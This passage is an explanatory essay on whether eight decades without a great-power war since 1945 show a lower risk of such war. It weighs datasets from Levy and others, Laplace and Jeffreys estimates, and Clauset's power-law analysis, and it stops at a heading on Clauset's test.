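# What a Long Run Without Catastrophe Shows About Risk: The Case of Great-Power War

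## The record since 1945 and the arithmetic of a run without war

A great-power war has at least one great power on each side, and a great power is a state with leading military strength that can act far beyond its own region. The two world wars are the best-known examples. The last undisputed great-power war ended on 2 September 1945, when Japan surrendered, so by the end of 2026 the world had gone 81 years without another. Historians and political scientists call this period the long peace. They disagree about its causes, how long it will last and, more basically, how much anyone can learn about the risk of an event from the fact that it has not happened.

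The political scientist Graham Allison, in an interview with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), called the run since 1945 the longest peace in modern history, and RealClearWorld's *The End of the Longest Peace?* (2025) dates the last longer one to the Roman Empire. Both claims depend on which states count as great powers and which wars count as wars between them. Under some other definitions, a great-power war began five years into the run, and the period without one is 73 years.

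### Which states and which wars count

In *Great Power Wars, 1495-1815*, a dataset of early modern wars, Levy (1994) defines a great power as a state with military strength well above that of other states, the ability to use it beyond its own borders, and recognition by others as a great power. The dataset includes only wars that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, counting only military personnel killed in fighting.

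These tests are hard to apply. Danilovic (2002), in *Conceptual and Operational Rules for Major Powers*, an appendix to a book on deterrence, found problems with each definition in use. Some are circular because they require a great power to be able to fight a major war, then define a major war as one that great powers fight. A strict test of reach would exclude Austria-Hungary and Japan, because both focused mainly on their home regions. And because governments seldom announce that they intend to act as great powers, scholars infer status afterward from what they did.

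Most researchers use an existing list of great powers. The most common one comes from the Correlates of War project, which catalogs states and wars from 1816 onward and uses the term "major power" with the same meaning. For the years since 1945, it lists the United States, the Soviet Union (later Russia), Britain and France, with China joining in 1950 and Germany and Japan rejoining in 1991.

Whether the Korean War counts as a great-power war depends on which list of great powers is used. The war began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis 2026) describes it as a civil war that quickly turned into an international conflict, part of a growing competition among the United States, the Soviet Union and China. Chinese troops fought American, British and French troops until the ceasefire of July 1953, so if China was a great power in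 1950, this was a great-power war. Of the four scholars' lists that Danilovic compared, one includes China from 1945, another from 1949 and a third from 1950. The fourth, by the theorist Kenneth Waltz, includes only the United States and the Soviet Union after 1945.

There is a fair case for not counting Korea as a great-power war. China in 1950 fought on its own border and had little means of fighting anywhere else, so it is a weak candidate for great-power status under any definition that requires the ability to fight far from home. Its status as a state was also unusual. The mainland government had no seat at the United Nations until 1971, and the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024) records a special ruling that treats it as the continuation of the earlier Chinese state.

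Siverson and Ward (2002), in *The Long Peace*, objected that scholars had bent their criteria to keep the run intact. J. David Singer, a founder of the Correlates of War project, had excluded Korea by confining the claim to a "central system" of states that did not include China, although he and a co-author had earlier written that the idea of a central system stopped making sense after the First World War. Siverson and Ward credit James Ray with observing that anyone who excludes Korea can exclude the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 on similar grounds, which would give Europe's great powers another long peace, from 1871 to 1914. If Korea is included, the postwar decades look much less peaceful. Siverson and Ward added up the months during which each pair of great powers was at war and got 78 for 1816 to 1913 and 99, all from Korea, for 1947 to 2000.

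So the record has two defensible versions. Either there has been no great-power war in 81 years, or there was one early on, followed by 73 years without another. Most writers use the first version without saying so, and the choice makes a large difference to the calculations.

### What Gaddis meant by peace

The historian John Lewis Gaddis named the period in a 1986 article, "The Long Peace: Elements of Stability in the Postwar International System." He wanted to explain why the United States and the Soviet Union had not fought a major war despite having many occasions for one. In passages that the political theorist Eqbal Ahmad (1991) quotes, Gaddis concedes that calling the period a "peace" stretches the word, and lists the greatest arms buildup in history, a series of devastating limited wars and a great deal of revolutionary and religious violence. In a closing passage that International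 Policy Digest reproduces, he hoped that later historians would remember the era as they remember the ages of Metternich and Bismarck, which contemporaries had not found especially peaceful either.

Ahmad disagreed, citing an estimate of 21 million dead in the wars of 1945 to 1990. He argued that those wars were part of how the great powers dealt with one another, and that an international system that kept producing them should be called a war system. His objection does not change the number of great-power wars, but it does affect what can be inferred from that number. If the superpowers pursued their rivalry through wars in Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan, then the fighting might have spread in each of those wars, and a count of zero great-power wars omits those occasions.

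Later writers used the phrase for different sets of states. Siverson and Ward found that Gaddis, Levy and John Vasquez meant only the two superpowers, while Charles Kegley meant all the great powers. Peace among all the great powers needs more explaining than peace between the superpowers, because the great powers had fought one another many times, while the United States and Russia had never fought a war since the American republic began in 1789. Siverson and Ward also ended the period in 1989, with the fall of the Berlin Wall, as writers on the Cold War tended to do. Here the long peace means the whole ongoing period since 1945 without a war between great powers.

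### The count for 2025

The run without great-power war continues amid a good deal of other fighting. In June 2026, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program reported 65 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2025, more than in any year since the series began in 1946 (*UCDP*, 2026). It had counted 61 in 2024 and 59 in 2023 (*UCDP*, 2025). Thirteen of the 2025 conflicts passed 1,000 battle deaths and so qualified as wars, the most since 1992.

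Eight of the 65 were conflicts between states, also a record, up from four in 2024 and two in 2023. *Conflicts are on the rise globally, at the highest level since WWII* (Bartlett, 2026) lists all eight: Russia against Ukraine, Iran against Israel, India against Pakistan, Thailand against Cambodia, Afghanistan against Pakistan, Israel's conflicts in Syria and in Yemen, and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. Great powers fought in several of them, but not against each other.

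The death toll is less certain than the number of conflicts. Uppsala estimates that organized violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025, including some 76,500 in attacks aimed at civilians, most notoriously in the Sudanese city of El Fasher. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026), a Peace Research Institute Oslo paper that uses Uppsala's data, gives more than 255,000. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused about 94,700 battle-related deaths, 62% of the world total.

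The record number of conflicts between states probably has some bearing on the risk of great-power war, since a war between great powers could grow out of a smaller one. In the release, Uppsala analyst Shawn Davies reads the increase as a sign of rising international tension. But the record is only eight conflicts, and the count was two just two years earlier. Bartlett reports that Therese Pettersson, who leads the project, would not tie the 2025 figure to any one policy or leader and said the increase has been under way for a decade.

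### Three questions that get confused

People discussing the long peace often confuse three questions: whether wars have become rarer, whether they have become smaller, and how likely a great-power war is now. These questions can have different answers. Nuclear weapons, for instance, might make great-power wars much rarer but the next one much larger.

Whether wars have become rarer depends on how their frequency is measured. The computer scientist Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, warns that different choices of conflict, variable and measure of change have led researchers to opposite conclusions. One measure divides the number of wars each year by the number of pairs of states that could fight. Because 50 states form 1,225 pairs and 200 states form 19,900, a world with the same number of wars in both periods would appear about sixteen times more peaceful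 only because it had more countries. Dividing deaths by world population has a similar effect, since population has grown so fast that the result nearly always falls. Either calculation can be appropriate, depending on the question. Dividing by population makes sense for estimating a person's chance of dying in a war. It would make sense for estimating the chance that a war begins next year only if there were some reason to think that each additional person makes war more likely, and Clauset finds little evidence of that.

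It is even harder to tell whether wars have become smaller, because their sizes vary so widely. Clauset tested a model that the English meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the middle of the twentieth century, using the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project lists for 1823 to 2003. The sizes fit a power law, a distribution in which very large events are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. In Clauset's fit, which holds for wars above about 7,000 battle deaths, wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare. He illustrates this by imagining that Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today. About 180 million people would be 17 centimeters tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. A long line of these people might well include no giants, and a long run of small wars might likewise occur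 even if large wars were as likely as before.

Average war deaths over a few decades can be low simply because none of the rare, very large wars happened in those decades. The Second World War, with 16.6 million battle deaths, is on a list whose smallest wars had 1,000.

The present risk is separate from the past rate of war. It is the chance of a great-power war next year, given the powers, weapons and disputes that exist then. The past rate is evidence about that risk, but needs some care to interpret.

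### Rates, and what it means for the rules to stay the same

The rate of great-power war is the chance that one begins in a given year. If the rate is 2%, there is a 98% chance each year that none begins.

Richardson's second claim was that wars between states follow a Poisson process, meaning that they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. Clauset found that this also fits the record from 1823 to 2003. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps ranging from zero to 18 years, and the spread of gaps looked like what chance alone would produce. In a Poisson process, a long quiet period does not make a war more or less likely in the next year, though it can change an observer's estimate of the rate.

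A process is stationary if its rules do not change over time. A fair die is stationary because the chance of a six is one in six on every throw, even after twenty throws without one. Much of the dispute over the long peace is about whether the process that produces great-power wars has changed since 1945. Clauset concluded that a stationary process could easily have produced the record of wars between states in general, though he "cannot rule out" a change in the rules, provided it was not dramatic.

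### What no war in 81 years can rule out

Take the version of the record with no great-power war since 1945. If the rate is constant, the chance of getting through one year without a war is one minus the rate. The chance of getting through two is that number times itself, and so on. Over T years the product comes very close to

chance of a quiet run = e^(−rate × T)

where e is about 2.718. With a rate of 10% a year, 81 quiet years have a chance of about 0.03%, so one can dismiss a constant rate of 10%. With a rate of 1% the chance is about 44%, so one cannot dismiss 1%. The boundary between the two depends on how improbable a result has to be before one refuses to believe in it. The usual convention is one in twenty. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and solving gives rate × T = 2.996, or near enough to three, so that the rate is 3/T. For 81 years that is 3.7% a year.

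Statisticians call this the rule of three, and doctors know it well because drug trials often end with no cases of a feared side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for people who assess such trials, states that if none of n patients had the reaction, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. The rule has been in the medical literature since at least 1975, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, and both papers warn that a drug may still cause a harm that nobody saw in a trial. The one-in-twenty cutoff behind the 95% interval is a convention, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose another. For the long peace, a cutoff of one in ten gives an upper limit of 2.8% a year, and one in a hundred gives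 5.7%.

At any constant annual rate above 3.7%, a run this long without a great-power war would occur less than one time in twenty. The 3.7% figure is not an estimate of the risk, and it does not mean that the risk is 95% likely to be below 3.7%. Every rate from zero to 3.7% passes the one-in-twenty test, and that range includes both no risk at all and a rate at which a great-power war is more likely than not within 19 years.

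The record since 1945 does not determine the rate of great-power war, even if one objects that the record is complete and therefore not a sample. The rate depends on what could have happened and what could happen next. Complete coverage does establish how many wars occurred. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a town where nearly everyone reports no burglary. One can be fairly sure that the town had few or none, whereas the same answer from a tenth of the town settles little. Historians have the complete list of great-power wars since 1945, and on this version of the record the number is exactly zero.

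### Estimating next year's risk from a count of zero

The oldest method for estimating the chance itself, rather than a ceiling on it, is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to whether the sun will rise tomorrow. As the philosopher of science John Norton states it, if something happened on s of n past occasions, the chance that it happens on the next is (s + 1)/(n + 2). Under this rule, after 81 years with no great-power war, the chance of one next year is 1/83, or about 1.2%.

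Before looking at any evidence, Laplace's rule treats every possible value of the chance of war, from 0% to 100%, as equally plausible. This flat starting distribution is called the prior, and the distribution after taking the evidence into account is the posterior. With nothing yet observed, the rule gives a 50% chance of war in the first year, and for this reason *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* argues that it usually overstates the chance of things that have never happened. The result also depends on the unit of time. Someone who counts in months starts with a 50% chance of war in the first month, which implies a much higher risk than 50% in the first year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a correction for events that occur over time. After 81 quiet years, the choice of unit makes almost no difference. Counting in months gives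 a 1.22% chance of war in the next year, and counting in years gives 1.20%.

The choice of prior still matters after eight decades of data. The statistician Harold Jeffreys devised a prior that gives consistent answers whether the unknown quantity is expressed as a probability, as odds or as the logarithm of the odds. A prior that is flat in one of these is lopsided in the others, which is one of the points at issue in *Rethinking Laplace's rule of succession*. Jeffreys' prior puts more weight near 0% and near 100% than Laplace's does. With no events in n years, it gives a chance of 0.5/(n + 1) for the next year, which here is 0.6%, half of Laplace's figure. Both priors are respectable ways to represent ignorance, but their estimates differ by a factor of two because a count of zero contains so little information.

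Under Laplace's rule, the chance of getting through the next m years without a war, after n years without one, is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). For the next 81 years that is about 50%. The chance shrinks toward zero as m grows, so someone using the rule could never gain any confidence that peace was permanent, however long it had lasted. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2024) discusses this counterintuitive consequence for universal generalizations, such as "this will never happen."

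A person who thinks permanent peace possible therefore has to give it an explicit prior probability, and the result depends on the alternatives. Suppose someone gives a 10% prior probability to the idea that great powers have stopped fighting each other for good, and spreads the other 90% evenly over all possible rates of war, as Laplace would. After 81 quiet years, the posterior probability of permanent peace is 90%. It is that high mostly because the alternatives included implausibly high rates. Half of the prior probability given to them was on rates above 50% a year, which the first few quiet years had already all but ruled out. If the person instead puts that entire 90% on a rate of 2% a year, the same evidence raises the probability of permanent peace from 10% to 36%.

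### Two rates, 81 years

Comparing two specific rates is the clearest way to see how much evidence the long peace provides. Suppose the only candidates are a constant rate of 2% a year, which on average is two great-power wars a century, and a constant rate of 0.5%, which is one every two centuries. These rates are illustrative. Counts of earlier wars by Levy and other scholars suggest various past rates, some well above 2%.

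If the chance of war is 2% a year, the chance of 81 years without one is 0.98 to the power of 81, or 19%. If it is 0.5% a year, the chance is 67%. These figures are likelihoods, which measure how probable the observed record is if a hypothesis is true. People often confuse this with how probable the hypothesis is. The 19% figure does not mean there is a 19% chance that the annual rate is 2%.

The quiet run was 3.4 times as probable under the lower rate as under the higher one. By Bayes' rule, someone updating on this evidence should multiply their odds between the hypotheses by that ratio. Even odds then become 3.4 to 1 for the lower rate, a probability of about 77%.

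That change also affects forecasts. Over 25 years, the chance of at least one great-power war is 40% at the higher rate and 12% at the lower. With even odds between the rates, the forecast is the average, about 26%. With odds of 77 to 23 in favor of the lower rate, it is about 18%. Eight decades without a great-power war therefore reduce the forecast for the next quarter century by about a third, but most people would still find an 18% chance alarming for nearly any other kind of catastrophe.

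The forecast still depends on the starting odds. After the same 81 years without a great-power war, someone who began 80% sure of the higher rate lowers their forecast from 34% to 27%, while someone who began 80% sure of the lower rate goes from 17% to 14%. The first forecast is still about twice the second.

Now suppose that the Korean War counts. The record becomes one great-power war in 81 years, and every figure moves.

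| | No great-power war since 1945 | Korean War counts as one |
|---|---|---|
| Upper 95% limit on the yearly rate | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Chance of war next year, Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Chance of war next year, Jeffreys' prior | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Probability of the 0.5% rate, starting from even odds | 77% | 46% |
| Chance of war in the next 25 years | 18% | 27% |

If the Korean War counts as a great-power war, the evidence slightly favors the higher rate, and the 25-year forecast stays close to its starting value. Offsetting that one war would take around ninety more years without another. The estimate therefore depends more on whether China was a great power in the autumn of 1950 than on anything that has happened between great powers since the Cold War ended. This sensitivity is uncomfortable, but it is expected with so few events.

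### Unsurprising under constant risk

If the risk of great-power war were a constant 2% a year, the chance of 81 years without one would be 19%, so the long peace would not be unusual. A conventional significance test would not reject the 2% rate, because 19% is well above the 5% threshold. But the long peace can still be evidence that the risk is lower than 2%.

The conclusion does not follow, because a significance test only measures how surprising the record would be if one hypothesis were true. The strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the record would be under other hypotheses. Two tosses of a fair coin both land heads one time in four, so that result is unsurprising. But a two-headed coin gives it every time, so anyone who already had some reason to suspect such a coin should multiply the odds of one by four. In much the same way, the long peace leaves the 2% rate believable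 but makes lower rates more believable than they were before.

The quiet run since 1945 has a likelihood of 19% if the annual risk of great-power war is 2%. A hypothesis that made the run certain would raise that likelihood by a factor of 5.1, so even the view that such a war became strictly impossible in 1945 can gain no more than 5.1 to 1 over the 2% rate from the record. Each further quiet year shifts the odds between the 2% and 0.5% rates by only about 1.5%, and it would take nearly 200 quiet years in all for the ratio to reach 20 to 1. A single war would cancel the evidence from most of a century of quiet years.

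The same run is stronger evidence that the rate has fallen if the past rate was higher. If the chance of a great-power war beginning used to be 5% a year, the chance of 81 years without one at that rate would be under 2%, and it would be hard to defend the view that the rate had stayed constant. Part of the disagreement over the long peace is therefore about how often great powers fought before 1945, which depends on the same questions of definition that make Korea a hard case.

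### An average over conditions that have changed

All of this assumes that the rate of war was constant over the whole period, and there is no reason to think it was. The years since 1945 include an American monopoly on nuclear weapons, the Cuban missile crisis, the collapse of the Soviet Union and the rise of China. The number of great powers also changed. Siverson and Ward count six pairs of great powers in 1947, ten from 1950 and 21 from 1991, so if every pair carried the same small risk of war, 1991 offered more than three times as many chances for war as 1947. Clauset would caution that pairs of states do not produce wars independently or with equal probability, and Britain and France in the 1990s were plainly a less dangerous pair than the United States and the Soviet Union in 1962.

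The formula for a quiet run still works when the rate varies from year to year, with the sum of the 81 yearly rates in place of rate × T. The chance of the record depends only on that sum, however the risk was spread across the years. A constant rate of 0.5% adds up to 0.405, and ten dangerous years at 3% each plus 71 years at about 0.15% each add up to about the same. Both histories make 81 quiet years 67% likely, so the absence of war is not evidence for one over the other.

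The two histories imply different risks for next year. In the first, the risk is 0.5%. In the second, it is either 3% or 0.15%, depending on which sort of year it is. Finding out which requires evidence beyond the absence of war, such as how close past crises came to war, what held the great powers back, and whether it still does. The 81 years without a great-power war only allow an estimate of the average risk, and the risk in 2027 may be very different.

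## The case that great-power war has become less likely

The more often great powers fought before 1945, the more strongly the long peace suggests a change. Nearly everyone who argues about that earlier rate starts from the political scientist Jack Levy's 1983 list of wars from 1495 to 1975. Levy later calculated from those five centuries that the great powers had about one chance in 200 of staying at peace from 1945 to 1989. The psychologist Steven Pinker, allowing for the Korean War, put the chance of 65 years of peace at one in a thousand. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller put the chance of 70 years of peace at about one in four. These estimates differ almost entirely because the three counted different wars.

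### Levy's 64 wars

Using his tests for a great power and a threshold of 1,000 battle deaths a year, Levy counts 119 wars in which at least one great power fought. Great powers fought on both sides in 64 of them. In the other 55, a great power fought a weaker opponent, as when France invaded Mexico in the 1860s. Joshua Goldstein's *Data Analysis 3*, a book chapter on cycles of war, reprints the list with the dates when each power joined and left the group. In 1495 the great powers were France, England, Spain, the Austrian Habsburgs and the Ottoman Empire. The Netherlands and Sweden joined in the seventeenth century and dropped out in the early eighteenth. The Ottomans dropped out in 1699 and Spain in 1808, while the United States joined in 1898, Japan in 1905 and China in 1949.

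The 64 great-power wars show the following pattern when grouped by the century in which they began. The death figures cover only the great powers' own forces.

| Wars that began in | Great-power wars | Battle deaths | Average per war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1495–1599 | 27 | 0.9 million | 33,000 |
| 1600–1699 | 17 | 3.8 million | 225,000 |
| 1700–1799 | 10 | 3.5 million | 350,000 |
| 1800–1899 | 5 | 2.3 million | 460,000 |
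| 1900–1975 | 5 | 21.7 million | 4.3 million |

The five wars in the last row are the First World War, the Russian Civil War (in which other great powers intervened), a short border war between the Soviet Union and Japan in 1939, the Second World War and the Korean War. In *War and Peace*, a survey of research on the causes of war, Levy (2002) wrote that great-power wars averaged one a decade over the five centuries and became steadily less frequent and more severe.

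The decline looks even steeper when measured in years at war. Goldstein found only three years between 1511 and 1606 in which no great powers were fighting each other. On Levy's list, great powers fought each other in 23 of the 130 calendar years from 1816 to 1945 and in four of the 81 since then, all during the Korean War. But years at war are a poor basis for calculating odds, because a war under way in one year will probably continue into the next, and the probabilities in dispute all concern outbreaks.

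Pinker (2012) found four patterns in Levy's list and similar data. Wars did not come in cycles, and chance played a large part in their timing. They grew more destructive until 1945 and then less so, and over the long term they became rarer and shorter. He concluded that the long peace reflects a real change in how states deal with one another, not "a gambler's lucky streak". He did not call it permanent, and he listed events that could break the trend, including a Chinese leader determined to settle Taiwan's status and an aging Putin who wanted to absorb one or two former Soviet republics.

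### Three sets of odds

In 1991, Levy put the probability of no war among the great powers from 1945 to 1989, given the previous five centuries, at about one in 200 ("about .005," as Siverson and Ward quote it). A constant rate of about 12% a year would make a 44-year run without such a war that improbable. Levy's full list gives a slightly higher rate of 14%, based on 63 great-power wars in the 451 years from 1495 to 1945.

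Pinker's figure comes from his book *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). He used the frequency of wars between great powers from 1495 to 1945 as a baseline to calculate the likelihood of a 65-year stretch with only one such war, Korea. At the baseline rate of 14% a year, one would expect nine wars in 65 years, and the chance of one or none is a little over one in a thousand. His calculation is correct if one accepts the baseline.

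Braumoeller, in *Only the Dead* (2019), put the rate at 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of seven decades without such a war is 24%, and the chance of the 44 years that Levy considered is 41%. But this rate is for a much rarer kind of war. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, a summary of his research, gives an average of two "systemic" wars a century since about 1500. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, an interview, he described them as "really really big wars" like the two world wars. Others found about the same number in the same history. Levy wrote that general or hegemonic wars have come at least once or twice a century since 1500, and Goldstein's table of the peak wars in each of his cycles has ten entries.

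Levy's list supports both rates. Great powers went to war with each other about seven times as often as they fought a systemic war. Over several decades, that difference in the yearly rate changes the odds of seeing no war by a factor of hundreds.

| Wars counted | Rate per year | Chance of none in 44 years | Chance of at most one in 65 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 great-power wars, 1495–1945 | 14% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
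| The same, minus wars against the Ottomans and with the Thirty Years' War as one | 10% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| The 8 great-power wars, 1816–1945 | 6% | 7% | 9% |
| Systemic wars, two a century | 2% | 41% | 63% |

The second row shows the result after two corrections that a skeptic might ask for. The first counts the Thirty Years' War as one war. Levy split it into four, which raises the early count. The second leaves out the 15 of Levy's 64 great-power wars in which the Ottoman Empire was on one side. Goldstein did the same in some of his analyses, on the view that the Ottomans stood outside the European system in the earliest centuries. With both corrections, the rate is 10% a year, which is Levy's one war a decade, and the odds against the long peace fall from about a thousand to one to about ninety to one.

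The starting date matters more. Levy's list has only eight great-power wars between Napoleon's defeat in 1815 and Japan's in 1945: the Crimean War, the three wars that unified Italy and Germany, and the four between 1914 and 1945. Pinker acknowledged that starting in 1815 "biases the test against us", because the peaceful nineteenth century then dominates the baseline, and gave two further figures to show that his conclusion still holds. He put the chance of at most four wars involving a great power in the postwar era below 0.004, and the chance of at most one war between European states at 0.0008.

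The first figure covers great powers fighting any opponent, and the second covers European states of any size, so neither is specific to wars between great powers. The first is also hard to reconcile with the record, since Levy's list has five such wars between 1950 and 1973, and the Gulf War followed in 1991. For wars between great powers, the baseline from 1816 gives a 9% chance of what Pinker described, not one in a thousand. In an interview with the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller called the peaceful nineteenth century "a real problem" for Pinker's thesis.

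The broad count is the better baseline for judging whether great powers have become less ready to fight one another at all, and it gives strong evidence that they have, since they fight far less often than they did before 1815. Braumoeller's narrower count is better for estimating the chance of another world war, but 81 years without one are too few to show that a rate of 2% a year has changed.

### A decline that began before the bomb

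According to the century table, great-power wars began at a rate of about 26% a year in the sixteenth century, 17% in the seventeenth, 10% in the eighteenth and 5% in the nineteenth. This is a problem for anyone who uses a single average rate as the baseline, as Levy and Pinker do. If the rate was already falling, an average over all five centuries overstates how much war anyone should have expected after 1945 and makes the change seem to have begun later than it did.

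*Great Power Warfare and the Decline of War Question* (2025), a working paper by the economist Michael Spagat's group at Royal Holloway, University of London, examines whether great-power wars in Western Europe have become less frequent since 1495. Using the war outbreaks in Levy's data, the group tested the hypothesis of a decline against that of a constant rate. They found a sustained decline that started well before 1945.

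Levy's full list allows a rough check of how strong the evidence is. The years from 1495 to 1699 make up 45% of the period up to 1945, so at a constant rate about 29 of the 63 great-power wars should have begun in them. But 44 did, and chance would produce a split that lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries. With the Ottoman wars removed and the Thirty Years' War counted as one war, 26 of 45 wars began in those years, a split that chance would produce about once in 15 tries. With these corrections, the evidence is suggestive rather than overwhelming. A test based on the date of every war, instead of one dividing line, uses more of the data.

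England and France fought each other repeatedly in the first three centuries of Levy's list, but Siverson and Ward count 125 years of peace between them from 1816 to 1940, before nuclear weapons existed. That peace lasted through two arms races, several colonial disputes and a fear of French invasion serious enough that Britain built coastal forts. Azar Gat, a professor of national security, also dates the sharp fall in war to 1815, especially in the developed world, although he calls nuclear weapons decisive in the peace among the great powers since 1945.

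If great-power wars were becoming rarer for centuries before Hiroshima, something other than nuclear weapons was the cause, and it may have continued to reduce the risk afterward. Had the rate kept halving each century, it would have been about 2.5% a year in the twentieth, and a run of 81 years with at most one war would have had a chance of about 40%. There would then be little left for nuclear weapons to explain. But four great-power wars began between 1914 and 1939, which does not fit that trend. If the rate had instead stayed at its average for 1816 to 1945, the same run would have had a chance of only 4%, so a new cause after 1945, nuclear or otherwise, could have done much to lower the rate. The early decline is therefore evidence against the view that deterrence was the only cause, but it does not show how much deterrence contributed.

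### Whose decline it is

The working paper calls the decline "meaningful, though localized", and critics of the wider thesis accept a similar claim. According to *Only the Dead and the Future of War*, Dan Reiter's 2020 review of Braumoeller's book, the book's main finding is that wars between states have become neither more nor less frequent in general since 1816, with an island of peace in Western Europe after 1945. In *Reasons for Skepticism, Part II*, a chapter of that book, Braumoeller writes that claims of a recent decline among rich Western countries are not "entirely wrong", but he objects to treating those countries as typical of the rest.

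The change within Western Europe is dramatic. Pinker (2013), in *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature*, writes that Western European countries started two new wars a year for six hundred years and have started none since 1945. The claim about the period since 1945 is true only of wars inside Europe, because Levy's list includes Britain and France fighting in Sinai in 1956.

The great powers most likely to fight each other now are outside Western Europe. The seven powers on the Correlates of War project's list form 21 pairs, and 11 of those include Russia or China. *After Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Is the Decline of War a Delusion?* (2024) defends the decline thesis by dividing the world into a "zone of peace" of all the developed countries and a "zone of war" of the less developed ones. Even if that division is right, it mainly gives reason to expect peace between pairs like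 France and Germany. A war between the United States and China would be between countries in different zones, and five centuries of Western European history are only indirect evidence about how likely it is.

Tanisha Fazal's *Is War in Decline?* (2025), a review of the data and theories, concludes that great-power wars have declined since 1945 but that war in general has not necessarily declined. Fazal argues that international norms, laws and institutions have changed how governments talk about and present war more than whether they wage it. For example, governments still fight wars but avoid declaring them or seizing large areas of land.

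Her argument is about war in general, but it also applies to the count of great-power wars, because a government that hides its part in a war may keep it out of the data. Reiter and two colleagues revised the standard list of wars since 1816, using a threshold of 500 battle deaths, and added Soviet participation in the Korean War and Chinese participation in the Vietnam War. Levy's list counts the United States as the only great power in Vietnam. If China's part was large enough to count, Vietnam had a great power on each side and the long peace contains two great-power wars. At the average rate for 1816 to 1945, the chance of at most two such wars in 81 years is 13%, so that record would hardly be remarkable.

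### Objections to the count

Any estimate from the years since 1815 depends on eight wars. With so few, the true yearly rate could plausibly have been anything from about 2.7% to 12%. At the low end, the chance of at most one war in the 81 years since 1945 would be 37%, and at the high end it would be below 0.1%. The longer baseline includes more wars, but most are from a Europe of dynasties and religious wars, whose relevance to the present is doubtful.

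The calculations also assume that the wars are independent of one another, which may not be true. Levy (2014), in *War in the modern great power system*, a reissue of the 1983 book, found that a new war is most likely while another is under way, and that this effect ends when the first war does. Wars therefore come in clusters, with longer gaps between the clusters than a constant rate would produce. The Russian Civil War grew out of the First World War, and the Soviet-Japanese border war was fought in the year the Second World War began. If each of those pairs counts as one event, the period from 1816 to 1945 has six events, and the chance of at most one in the following 81 years rises from 4% to 11%.

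Levy also found no evidence that a war makes states averse to fighting the next one. This is a problem for the view that great-power war declined because the world wars made the great powers less willing to fight.

The number of pairs of great powers that could fight each other also changes over time, which changes the number of chances for war. Siverson and Ward found an average of 19.9 pairs a year from 1871 to 1913 and 11.8 from 1947 to 2000, with one arguable great-power war in each period. They therefore judged the earlier peace more remarkable.

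This objection has weakened with time. If the same seven powers still qualify, there have been 21 pairs of great powers since 2000. Counting each pair once per year gives about 860 pair-years for 1871 to 1913 and nearly 1,200 for 1947 to 2026, and the later period still has only one war. In the sixteenth century, Levy's list has only four or five great powers, which made six to ten pairs and about 900 pair-years, and they fought 27 wars. Changes in membership cannot account for a difference of that size, although about half of today's pairs are close allies and add little to the danger.

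The list of great powers also affects the count, because a war counts only if each side includes a state that was on the list at the time. Russia suffered 120,000 battle deaths in its war with the Ottoman Empire in 1877–78, more than all the great powers together suffered in any great-power war of the sixteenth century. Levy's list of great-power wars leaves it out because the Ottomans had lost great-power status in 1699. It also leaves out the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, because Japan became a great power only in 1905.

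Some skeptics suspect that the long peace is a lull in a cycle, but if there was a cycle, it seems to have stopped. Pinker saw no cycles in the data. Goldstein, using the same wars, found that great-power fighting peaked roughly every fifty years from the sixteenth century to the First World War, though the Second World War came too early for the pattern. His longest completed cycle lasted 65 years, and 81 years have now passed since the Second World War.

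The strongest reason not to take comfort from the falling frequency of great-power wars is that they have become more severe. They began about a quarter as often between 1900 and 1975 as in the sixteenth century, but on average they killed about 130 times as many of the great powers' soldiers. Population growth explains only part of the increase. The Ottoman War of 1537–47, the deadliest great-power war of its century, killed about 1,300 great-power soldiers for every million Europeans, while the Second World War killed about 94,000.

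Some of this decline comes from how wars are counted. Most of the sixteenth-century wars on Levy's list involved two great powers. The First World War involved eight, with about a dozen pairs of them at war, but it also counts as one war. As alliances widened, quarrels that might once have appeared on the list as several small wars appeared as one enormous one. The number of wars can therefore fall while the risk of dying in one rises. Goldstein, whose data ended in 1975, suggested that a new era had begun around 1945, in which great-power wars would be even rarer, but shorter and deadlier.

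## The case that the record is too short to show a change

Several statisticians and political scientists argue that the long peace could be luck, and that the deadliest wars are so rare that it will take many more decades to tell whether it is. Most of them study wars between states of every size, not only great powers, which gives them more data but less direct evidence about great-power war.

### Richardson's law and a game of dice

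The argument starts from Lewis Fry Richardson's claims that wars follow a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a power law, a pattern researchers now call Richardson's law. If he was right, a world war is a very large draw from the same distribution as border wars.

A game with a die shows what the two claims imply together. Suppose a war begins every two years and starts at 1,000 battle deaths. Someone rolls the die. If it lands on three or higher, the war ends. If it lands on one or two, the death toll grows tenfold and they roll again. On average, a third of wars reach 10,000 deaths, a ninth reach 100,000, and one in 81 reaches 10 million, or one every 162 years. These proportions are close to the real ones, since Clauset found that wars ten times as deadly are about 3.4 times as rare.

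In this game, 80 years contain 40 wars, and 61% of the time none of them reaches 10 million deaths. The wars in such a stretch kill about 1.4 million people in total, on average, so a single war of 10 million deaths in the next stretch would kill seven times as many. A historian comparing the two periods would see an enormous change and could probably find good reasons for it, even though the die never changed. Forty wars would be plenty for estimating the average size of a war if sizes followed a bell curve, but with a heavy tail the estimate is usually far too low.

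### Clauset's test

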